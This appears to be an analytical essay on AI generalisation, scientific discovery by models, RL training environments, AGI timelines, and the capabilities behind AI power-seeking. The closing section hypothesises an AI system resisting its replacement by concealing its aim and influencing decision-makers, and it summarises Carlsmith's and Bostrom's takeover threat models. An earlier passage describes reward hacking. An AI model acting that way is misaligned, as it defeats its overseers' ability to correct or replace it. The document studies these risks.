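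Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, has tested how much saved notes help with the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Agno reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15% in 9,422 actions when it started without notes. In three runs that started with notes, it scored 100%, 100% and 94.81%, and took between 7,189 and 7,891 actions. Agno also gave notes from GPT-5.6 to other models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78% and 96.42% in two runs, and Grok 4.6 scored 89.31%, while Claude Opus 5 had reached only 59.13%. Agno's software differs from the official harnesses, so these figures aren't comparable with ARC Prize's.

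A model's score when it uses another model's notes is weak evidence of how well it learns, because it can follow rules that the other model discovered. The notes covered the games being tested, and would help less with a game whose rules were new.

Notes work best for things a model can put into words and later retrieve when they are needed. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and she couldn't pass this on in a manual. Retrieval also needs a cue, so a question only about shipping costs might not bring up a note about valves that crack in the cold. And a mistaken note can cause errors in every later session until it is corrected.

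### Changing the parameters during use

The alternative is to let the model's parameters change as it works. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the few examples in a new task before it answers. This technique was the breakthrough of the 2024 ARC competition, where a system using it scored 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using test-time training and artificial practice puzzles. Its model had only 4 billion parameters and cost 20 cents a puzzle to run. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 a puzzle, though the two scores come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

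StochasticGoose won a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. The program used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Frontier language models scored far lower on the full test the following spring, but that test used different games. StochasticGoose also succeeded largely by searching through possible actions efficiently rather than by understanding what the games required.

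These systems show that a small model can improve a lot by adapting its parameters to the task at hand. They were not tested for continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities. Continual learning is harder because every change to shared parameters can disrupt other abilities, as the experiments on training order showed. A system that learned from its work every day would face this risk with each new task.

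Sutskever thinks continual learning should change what people mean by AGI. He argues that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning throughout their lives. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that many copies could learn different jobs and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. That would require merging the copies' parameter changes without forgetting, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. A suitable test would have a model play dozens of games in sequence, with its notes erased between games. If the model learned continually, it would need fewer actions on later games and could still play the first one at the end.

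## Finding new connections between fields

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that two groups of medical researchers had findings that fit together but weren't reading each other's work. One group had shown that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other had shown that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson found no paper connecting the two. He proposed in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that fish oil might help these patients. Three years later DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a small controlled trial in which it delayed attacks in the cold, though only in patients whose syndrome wasn't caused by another disease.

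Researchers now call this literature-based discovery. If some papers connect A to B, others connect B to C, and none connects A to C, a possible link between A and C is worth testing. The difficulty depends on where the search starts. Someone who already suspects a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome only has to find the blood changes that connect them, much as a model does when it answers a two-hop question. Someone who starts from Raynaud's syndrome alone has to find both the blood changes and the fish oil. A system that makes connections unprompted would start without either the syndrome or the fish oil.

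Most links of this kind don't lead to a discovery. Inflammation, for example, comes up in papers on hundreds of diseases and many foods, so it would connect almost any food to almost any disease. A single success means little unless we know how many other attempts failed. It also matters who picked the problem, thought of the method and checked the answer, because a person who did the first two may have supplied the connection rather than the model.

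### Why models had found so little

Language models are trained on far more text about medicine, chemistry and engineering than any person has read. Patel asked why none of them had still produced a major breakthrough or an unexpected insight. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, called this a puzzle, since tens of millions of people had by then used the models seriously.

One possible obstacle to AI models finding new connections between fields is that a deployed model can't learn, because its parameters are fixed. Gwern knows of no one with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, who has produced a major new idea. But a model can work on one problem for hours and keep its intermediate results in its context, so fixed parameters may matter less for a single discovery than for a long series of them.

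Gwern's other answer is that models never think about anything unless someone asks them to. People have ideas in the shower about things they haven't considered for years, and the brain's "default mode network" becomes active when they aren't concentrating on anything. A model does the task in its prompt and stops, so it won't compare a paper on fish oil with one on cold fingers unless the task calls for it.

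Sean Goedecke, who writes about software, considered two further explanations. One was that models might need to run physical experiments, but that wouldn't explain why they had made so little progress in mathematics. The other was that perhaps nobody had built software for generating ideas, as companies had for writing code.

Gwern sketches a program that would draw two facts at random from a store and have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model would judge each idea, and the program would add those that passed to the store for use in later combinations. The scheme relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one.

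### The size of the search

A store of n facts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten facts make 45 pairs and a million make about 500 billion. If a model wrote 1,000 tokens about each of those 500 billion pairs, it would produce 500 trillion tokens, about 33 times as much text as a 15-trillion-token training set. Checking every group of three would be hopeless, since a million facts make about 170 million billion of them. Gwern thinks this may not matter, because a useful pair goes back into the store as a single item and can then combine with a third fact.

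The critic is a bigger problem than the volume of text. Suppose 10,000 of the 500 billion pairs are worth pursuing, and the critic approves all of them but also approves one in a thousand of the worthless pairs. Somebody would then have to test about 500 million approved pairs, of which only one in 50,000 would be any good.

Swanson's method narrows the search to facts that share a middle term. If each of the million facts has known links to 100 others, there are at most about 5 billion chains from A through B to C, a hundredth of the number of possible pairs. The most valuable connections may have no recorded middle term, though. Gwern suspects that the most distant pairs may be the important ones, in which case any shortcut could miss them. Based on the human example, he guesses that background search would cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work, and he doubts that many users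 would pay that for an occasional insight.

If Gwern is right, models should do much better when a person has already chosen the problem, since that removes most of the search. They should do better still in a field with a reliable critic. Mathematics has Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

### From finding papers to finding proofs

An early claim of AI discovery in mathematics was mistaken. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Finding them was still useful,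 especially where results were scattered or authors used different terms for the same thing. Retrieving existing work was also half of what Swanson did.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a new result, a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four partners at that distance. With a spacing of 1/5, it has 12, four of them five steps away along its row and column, and eight of them three steps away along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A spacing of 1/√325 gives 24, because 325 is the sum of two squares in three different ways (1 + 324, 36 + 289 and 100 + 225).

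A question about distances turned into a number theory question about which whole numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. Erdős used this connection to do slightly better than a simple grid, and he conjectured that nobody could improve on his result. Most experts agreed. A team at OpenAI asked an internal model trained for general reasoning whether he was right. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model beat his record after hundreds of pages of argument.

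People posed the problem and the model found the construction. The link between geometry and number theory was 80 years old, and a model could have read about it. Another Erdős problem, number 1196, provides better evidence of new connections. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Nature* that mathematicians working on it noticed the tools linking subfields in surprising ways. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, went further in September, saying that Claude's work showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

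Models can also produce results that contradict the literature. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. A system that only reproduced what people had written would have repeated the paper's mistake.

### How many attempts failed

Success stories leave out how many problems the models attempted. In its FrontierMath Erdős trial, Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems under a fixed budget, and the model solved two (3%). With so few successes, the underlying rate could be anything from under 1% to about 10%.

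OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so 9% of them led to a published result. OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372 results, or about 6% of the problems posed. The two trials used different problems and budgets, and the difference between 3% and 6% could easily be chance. Both rates are remarkable for questions that specialists had failed to answer, though the models still failed on well over 90% of them.

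OpenAI says that almost every result came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, the model chose its own methods. Outsiders can't confirm this for most of the results, because a prompt can contain a strong hint and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. Sutherland also wants the company to publish the problems its model couldn't solve.

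About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but with errors, some perhaps serious, among those without a Lean proof. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the findings.

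People still need to check a Lean proof, because Lean confirms that an argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in formal proof at Imperial College London, said people should check that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that many of the October results had not been through these checks by mid-November.

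In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

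The origin of the ideas is also in dispute. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it.

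On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results, including a proof of a conjecture about how waves smooth out over time. OpenAI says this result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. The two are related because a wave can be split into packets that each travel along a thin, straight tube. If tubes pointing in all directions could squeeze into a tiny region, the packets could pile up there and make the wave far more intense than the wave conjecture allows. Mathematicians had known of this link for decades, so the model did not discover it.

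Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast a computer can solve certain logic problems. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis are examining the disproof, but they and their colleagues stressed that taking part in the review doesn't certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has kept its 1,147-page proof private while five physicists review it, so it is too early to count the result as a discovery.

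### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, predicts that the prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as they could be. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

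He started from a neighbouring subject. In some ways polynomials behave like whole numbers: x² − 1 factors into (x − 1)(x + 1), just as 15 factors into 3 × 5. Mathematicians can therefore state a version of Riemann's hypothesis that uses polynomials in place of whole numbers, and this version is much easier to prove. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a statement of this kind, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root m times over, there are at most D/m solutions.

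Stepanov used calculus to show that the roots repeat. For example, the polynomial (x − 3)² = x² − 6x + 9 has a repeated root at 3, and its derivative, 2x − 6, is also zero there. This step fails for whole numbers because they have no derivative. The number 9 has a repeated factor, since it is 3 × 3, but it doesn't vary with anything, so it can't be differentiated in the same way.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a chain of mathematical transformations that could replace the derivative, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. On this account, Alpöge chose the problem and brought the method over from the neighbouring subject, and Claude did much of what followed. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end but says he hasn't yet mastered them, so he can't be sure how original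 they are. The work took months of repeated attempts under his guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

The checking was unusually thorough. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof, because the written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that the proof was correct. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. Lean's checker has versions in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

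Nobody yet knows whether the proof contains the new connection Tao had in mind. He found on a first look that it draws on much of the Langlands program, a large effort to connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, which combined ideas people had tried but never managed to put together. His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much is new theory and how much is existing technique, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

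A proof that uses only familiar ideas can still be a good example of connecting existing knowledge. Swanson added no new facts about blood or fish oil either. By that standard, the weaker October result already counts if the model assembled the pieces itself. But mathematicians had singled out the problem long before, and the goal was stated precisely enough for a computer to check whether it had been met.

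### Research without a proof checker

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, people chose the problem and supplied at least some of the evidence, and Claude's contribution depends on how much of the answer was already in what they shared. Laboratory tests could show that the enzymes work as described, but not who made the connection. A full record of the prompts would help settle that.

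Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

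Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the trial separates doing the work correctly from judging whether it answers the question, which a proof in Lean does not. A mathematical argument that passes every check has answered the question, but in most research someone also has to decide whether the experiment was the right one and whether its result means anything. An agent can write flawless code without making either judgment.

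In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) argues that no model can yet learn, reason and transfer knowledge across the natural sciences. Ho calls the present an age of "fragmented genius", in which AlphaFold covers proteins and other models cover stars, but each is separate from the rest. Language models are trained on papers from every field, but most of the evidence is in telescope, sensor and scanner measurements that never appear as text.

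To test for transfer, Ho would compare a model trained on one field and then a second with a model trained only on the second, using the same total computing power. Small and medium-sized tests of this kind have succeeded in fluid dynamics, where training on simulations of oceans or biological fluids improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. Much the same equations govern all of these fields, so the tests don't show that training on chemistry would help with climate. Ho says researchers lack a rigorous way to measure how much knowledge transfers between disciplines. She suggests mapping which datasets help with which others, then comparing that map with the links already in the literature. Two fields whose datasets helped with each other but whose papers rarely cited each other would be a good place to look for a connection like Swanson's.

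The year's main results in mathematics came after Ho's essay but don't refute it. In them, models combined ideas from many parts of a single discipline whose knowledge consists almost entirely of text. Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

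Choosing a question may be harder to automate than answering it. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans than anyone had thought necessary. It drew on many areas of mathematics and began when people asked how few measurements would be enough. The mathematician believes current models wouldn't have come up with that question, though this is a judgement, not a test result.

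OpenAI's October release may contain evidence against that view. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them rather than anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked.

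## Whether breadth can be added one domain at a time, and how soon

A system could become broad with very little transfer. Its developer would list the kinds of work people do, build training exercises for each, and train one model on all of them until almost every request resembled something it had been trained on. The model might then value pensions and schedule nurses equally well, even though learning one skill had not helped it learn the other. This is the task-based approach that Drexler defended and Ngo doubted, applied to the whole economy. How far it can go depends on how many resources each kind of work takes to add, and on whether a model can be trained on it at all.

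### Training environments

The exercises take place in reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, along with the files and data that determine what its actions do. Each task has an instruction and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI, describe a copy of Airbnb in which a model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer.

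Specialised start-ups build many of these environments. Firms such as Mercor and Surge, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and laboratories increasingly build their own. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, but demand is now growing for ones that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

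If a model fails every attempt at a task, RL has nothing to reinforce, so developers want it to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time from the start. At a 3% success rate, a batch of 64 attempts has an 86% chance of including a success, compared with 6% at a 0.1% success rate. This route therefore needs some generalisation, because a model must have a slight grasp of a new kind of work before it can practise. Developers can provide this initial grasp with worked examples, if they can find someone to write them.

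The grader also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. For example, a model that has to fix a bug might find a later version of the program that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently called this resistance the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

### The price of a thousand domains

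Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, according to Barber and Denain. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees estimated that a good copy of a complex product like Slack costs around $300,000.

The computing needed to train a model on a task often costs more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at a task, each producing 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $480. If developers reuse the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells training environments and made this estimate to argue that developers should pay for better ones, so it has an interest in a high figure.

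As a rough illustration using these prices, suppose that covering one domain takes 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, $2,400 of computing per task, and ten software copies at $300,000 each. The total is about $10 million. The quantities are guesses, and there is no agreed definition of a domain, so only the comparison matters.

If domains don't help each other, a thousand of them cost 1,000 × $10 million = $10 billion. Now suppose instead that each domain lowers the cost of the next by 0.5%. The total is then

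$10 million × (1 − 0.995^1000) / 0.005 = $1.99 billion

| Domains trained | Total at a fixed cost | Total at a falling cost | Cost of the latest domain, if falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $98 million | $9.6 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | $788 million | $6.1 million |
| 500 | $5 billion | $1.84 billion | $820,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $1.99 billion | $67,000 |

By the end, a small amount of transfer reduces the cost of adding a domain to less than 1% of what the first one cost. After ten domains, however, a developer would have saved only about 2%, which is far too little to notice among the ordinary differences between projects.

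Prices could fall without any transfer, because one copy of Slack can serve many domains and builders get better at their work. They could also rise despite transfer, since developers probably start with the easiest domains. A better test would be to count how many practice tasks a model needs to reach a set standard in a domain its RL hasn't covered. If domains don't help each other, a model trained on 200 domains would need as many tasks as an otherwise identical one trained on 100. With the 0.5% saving per domain, it would need about 39% fewer.

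In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin said that AI labs might have measured how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks, but that he knew of no published results.

A large developer could afford even the fixed total. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, and a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. In the illustration, environments and tasks account for about half the cost of each domain, so $1 billion would buy enough of them for 200 domains a year.

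Quality may be harder to ensure, as one founder said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Volume is also a problem. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a typical benchmark has a few dozen to a few hundred handwritten tasks, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) compares all this effort to the era of expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' rules by hand, and argues that a system which needs so much specially prepared material must lack "the critical core of learning". But even people who learn quickly benefit from practice. Laboratories might well pay $1 billion for a modest improvement in a valuable field even if their models generalised well, because that is small beside what they spend on computing.

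### Work that is hard to check

Karpathy argues that how far AI can automate a task depends above all on whether a model can practise it. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes his three conditions: the model must be able to start again, it must be able to make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to score each one. When a task doesn't meet these conditions, he writes in a passage reproduced by MarketNews, developers have to hope that the model generalises, or use weaker methods such as imitation. He thinks this explains why models' abilities are so uneven across tasks.

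In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei makes the bolder prediction that any solvable problem with the right properties for checking will be solved within a few years. That would still leave out a great deal of work. Calculating a payroll meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, but running a company meets none, because nobody can restart the company from last January to try another strategy, each attempt takes years, and a good decision can lose money through bad luck.

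Steve Newman, who writes about AI and software, argues in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* that this kind of training is a poor fit for slow work. Each attempt yields roughly one bit of information, which is whether the model succeeded or failed, and that is too little when an attempt takes a month rather than a minute. Developers can run many attempts at once in a simulation, but only if it represents the work well enough.

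Splitting a long project into short tasks helps less than one might expect. Newman notes that when he finishes one part of a large program, he understands the rest a little better, and several of these lessons may eventually lead him to rethink the whole design. If a separate agent did each part and then lost its memory, only the lessons it had written down would remain.

Developers can also have a language model grade work against written criteria, which lets them train models on tasks that have no simple test, such as writing legal memos or market reports. The trained model learns to satisfy the grader, so the method works only as well as the grader can distinguish a sound memo from one that is merely persuasive.

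Test results so far fit this division between short, well-specified tasks and whole jobs. OpenAI's GDPval consists of specific computer tasks from 44 professions. Wiblin reports that the best models beat human professionals on about 40% of them in September 2025. By July 2026, AI graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. People had graded the original results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In AA-Briefcase, a newer test, models must do a month's work in fields such as product management, using thousands of disorganised files. Fable ranked first but met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

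Some work is easy to check but too specialised to be worth an AI laboratory's attention. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, thinks individual companies' needs are too small to justify it. A company could train a model for itself. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports Karpathy's advice that founders should build an environment where a model's work in their field can be checked, if they are able to, even if the laboratories have ignored that field. But only that company's model would gain the new skill. Newman doubts that developers could easily merge a model that had learned accounting on the job with one that had learned therapy, because their networks would have changed in different ways. Developers would also have to keep clients' secrets out of the combined model.

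### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skills, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out unfamiliar problems. Newman suggested in August 2025 that language models have superhuman crystallised knowledge and that this hides a weakness in fluid intelligence. He asked whether relying on this knowledge was a dead end that works well for benchmarks but poorly for much real work, or a feasible path to human-level performance.

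If models' intelligence is mostly crystallised, they will improve fastest where developers have data and a reason to use it. They would improve quickly at programming and lag far behind at work with slow or ambiguous results. Models could still become very useful, because most people spend much of the working day on things they have done many times before. The answer to Newman's question therefore depends partly on how much of what people do requires real insight, which he also asks.

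Part of his evidence is out of date. He argued that if models could learn a new idea from a few examples, they would do well on ARC-AGI puzzles, and they were still failing the newer ones. Since then, frontier models have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Practice on similar puzzles may explain some of that success, but OpenAI's mathematical results are harder to explain as memorized answers, because nobody had solved those problems before.

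Fluid and crystallised intelligence may not be entirely separate either. A model trained in thousands of varied environments could learn how to explore unfamiliar ones, much as game-playing programs began to handle new levels after training on thousands of others. Its fluid intelligence would then come partly from practice. Even a proponent of the crystallised-intelligence hypothesis gave only about a 20% chance that it would seriously slow AI progress relative to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

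### Forecasts and what they assume

*Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025) sets out a slow scenario and a fast one. In the slow scenario, data are scarce and models struggle with problems that aren't clearly defined, so AI improves gradually until 2035 without transforming the economy. The fast scenario reaches AGI by 2028. It requires artificial training data, AI that speeds up AI research, and breakthroughs in continual learning and real-world problem-solving.

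The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes the fast scenario seriously. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that models' time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours would reach 160 hours, about a working month, in 13 to 15 months. The measurements come mainly from software tasks, which are easy for models to practise. But the group expects AI to automate programming first and then the rest of AI research, which would produce better systems for everything else, so its argument doesn't require practice at programming to make a model better at law.

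Wiblin's own forecast is similar but less certain. He would be shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2026, can imagine it in 2027 and finds it plausible in 2028. But he also sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The later milestone is harder partly because it includes physical work, such as assembling a model car.

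The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median estimate of 80% that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, in 2047. One person who held both of the median expert views would see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The definition is demanding, because the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

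The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI before 2050. But benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to check, so they may provide little evidence about the occupations that will take longest.

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and called the AI agents of the time "slop". Two months later, according to Wiblin, Karpathy compared the newest ones to a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. These later remarks were about programming, which meets all three of his conditions, so they are only weak evidence that he now expects AGI much sooner.

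LeCun doesn't think larger language models will reach human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, a system that predicts an abstract summary of what will happen next instead of every word or pixel. A robot using one version moved objects it had never seen. If this works, such a system could learn about cause and effect once and apply it in many fields, but it would need a lot of data of its own. Start-ups already pay people to film themselves doing housework with head-mounted cameras. Transformer also reports that Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas.

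Marcus rejects the idea that AGI is close. In a talk reported by R&D World, he said AI systems often struggle outside "the kinds of things they've been trained on", a weakness he first wrote about in 1998. He favours combining specialised parts and thinks AGI may not be the right goal for now. If he is right, adding domains would extend what a model can do without making it reliable on unfamiliar cases.

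### Definitions and expectations about transfer

Different definitions explain a good part of the spread. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, although they come from the same site and probably from many of the same people. The institute's panel gave a date 18 years after the later of these, but it used a different definition and asked different people, so it is unclear exactly how much of that gap each difference explains.

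People also disagree when they have roughly the same milestone in mind. Wiblin describes some in the industry who expect superintelligence in 2028 and others who think it is 15 to 25 years away. He attributes the disagreement to four unknowns:

- how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help
- whether current models lack something essential, such as the ability to generalise far beyond their training
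- how much practice on checkable tasks improves other work
- how much automated research would speed up progress

Two of these, the second and third, are directly about generalisation.

A strict definition also matters more when transfer is weak. Suppose AGI requires success in 1,000 occupations, and by a certain year there is a 99.9% chance for each that AI can do it. If AI has to master each one separately and the chances are independent, the probability that it can do all of them is only 37%. If one general ability underlies them all, AI would master them at about the same time, and the probability is close to 99.9%. Someone who accepts the institute's definition can therefore still expect AGI soon if they expect strong transfer. If they expect weak transfer, their forecast depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master.

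### Whether AI research would shorten the route

AI systems can already build environments. Hugging Face's *Environments* lists a collection of 1,000 artificial ones with 10,000 tasks. But a laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many copies of websites are useless because their makers had AI write them carelessly and left them full of bugs. In the earlier illustration, making the environments and tasks free would cut the cost by only about half, because computing for 1,000 domains would still cost $4.8 billion. Faster research wouldn't shorten a clinical trial or the wait to find out whether a company's strategy had worked.

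Computing power could also limit the research. Wiblin suggests that if Anthropic replaced all its staff with AI, its progress might be only twice as fast, or it might be ten or twenty times as fast. He mentions a researcher who can now do in an afternoon some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago. Such improvements in tools have only kept the field moving at roughly the same pace, because the remaining problems have become harder.

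The largest gain would come from a way of learning that needed far fewer examples. Finding it would take good judgement about which ideas to pursue, which is hard to practise because testing an idea at full scale can take weeks and a great deal of computing. Anthropic has compared Claude Mythos's suggestions with its researchers' decisions. Mythos proposed a better direction 64% of the time when the researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, but only 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. AI also judged these results. If AI found such a method, developers would no longer need thousands of exercises for each kind of work, and a model might learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

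## The abilities a plan against human institutions would need

A system that plans against a government, company or court has an aim that the institution would block if it understood it, whereas in most jobs that developers train models for, nobody is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a company decides to replace the AI system that manages its purchasing, and the system aims to keep that role. The system would have to find out about the decision, work out who could reverse it, influence those people and hide its aim from them. If a manager became suspicious, she could withdraw its access, call in auditors or ask a court to freeze an account. The plan would have to allow for each of these responses, and preferably for some that nobody has used before.

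Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread, while an agent with its own aim could work against the people containing it. He expects many such agents would seek power, because power helps with almost any aim. Whether a system with that motive could succeed depends on its abilities and on what people allow it to do.

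### Four lists

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes six "cognitive superpowers" that might matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains what each is for. Intelligence amplification lets the system improve itself, and strategising lets it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation wins support, and hacking obtains hardware and money. Technology research could produce weapons or surveillance, and economic productivity pays for the rest. Bostrom measures these powers relative to other agents, so a system could lose one if others caught up, even if its own abilities had not declined.

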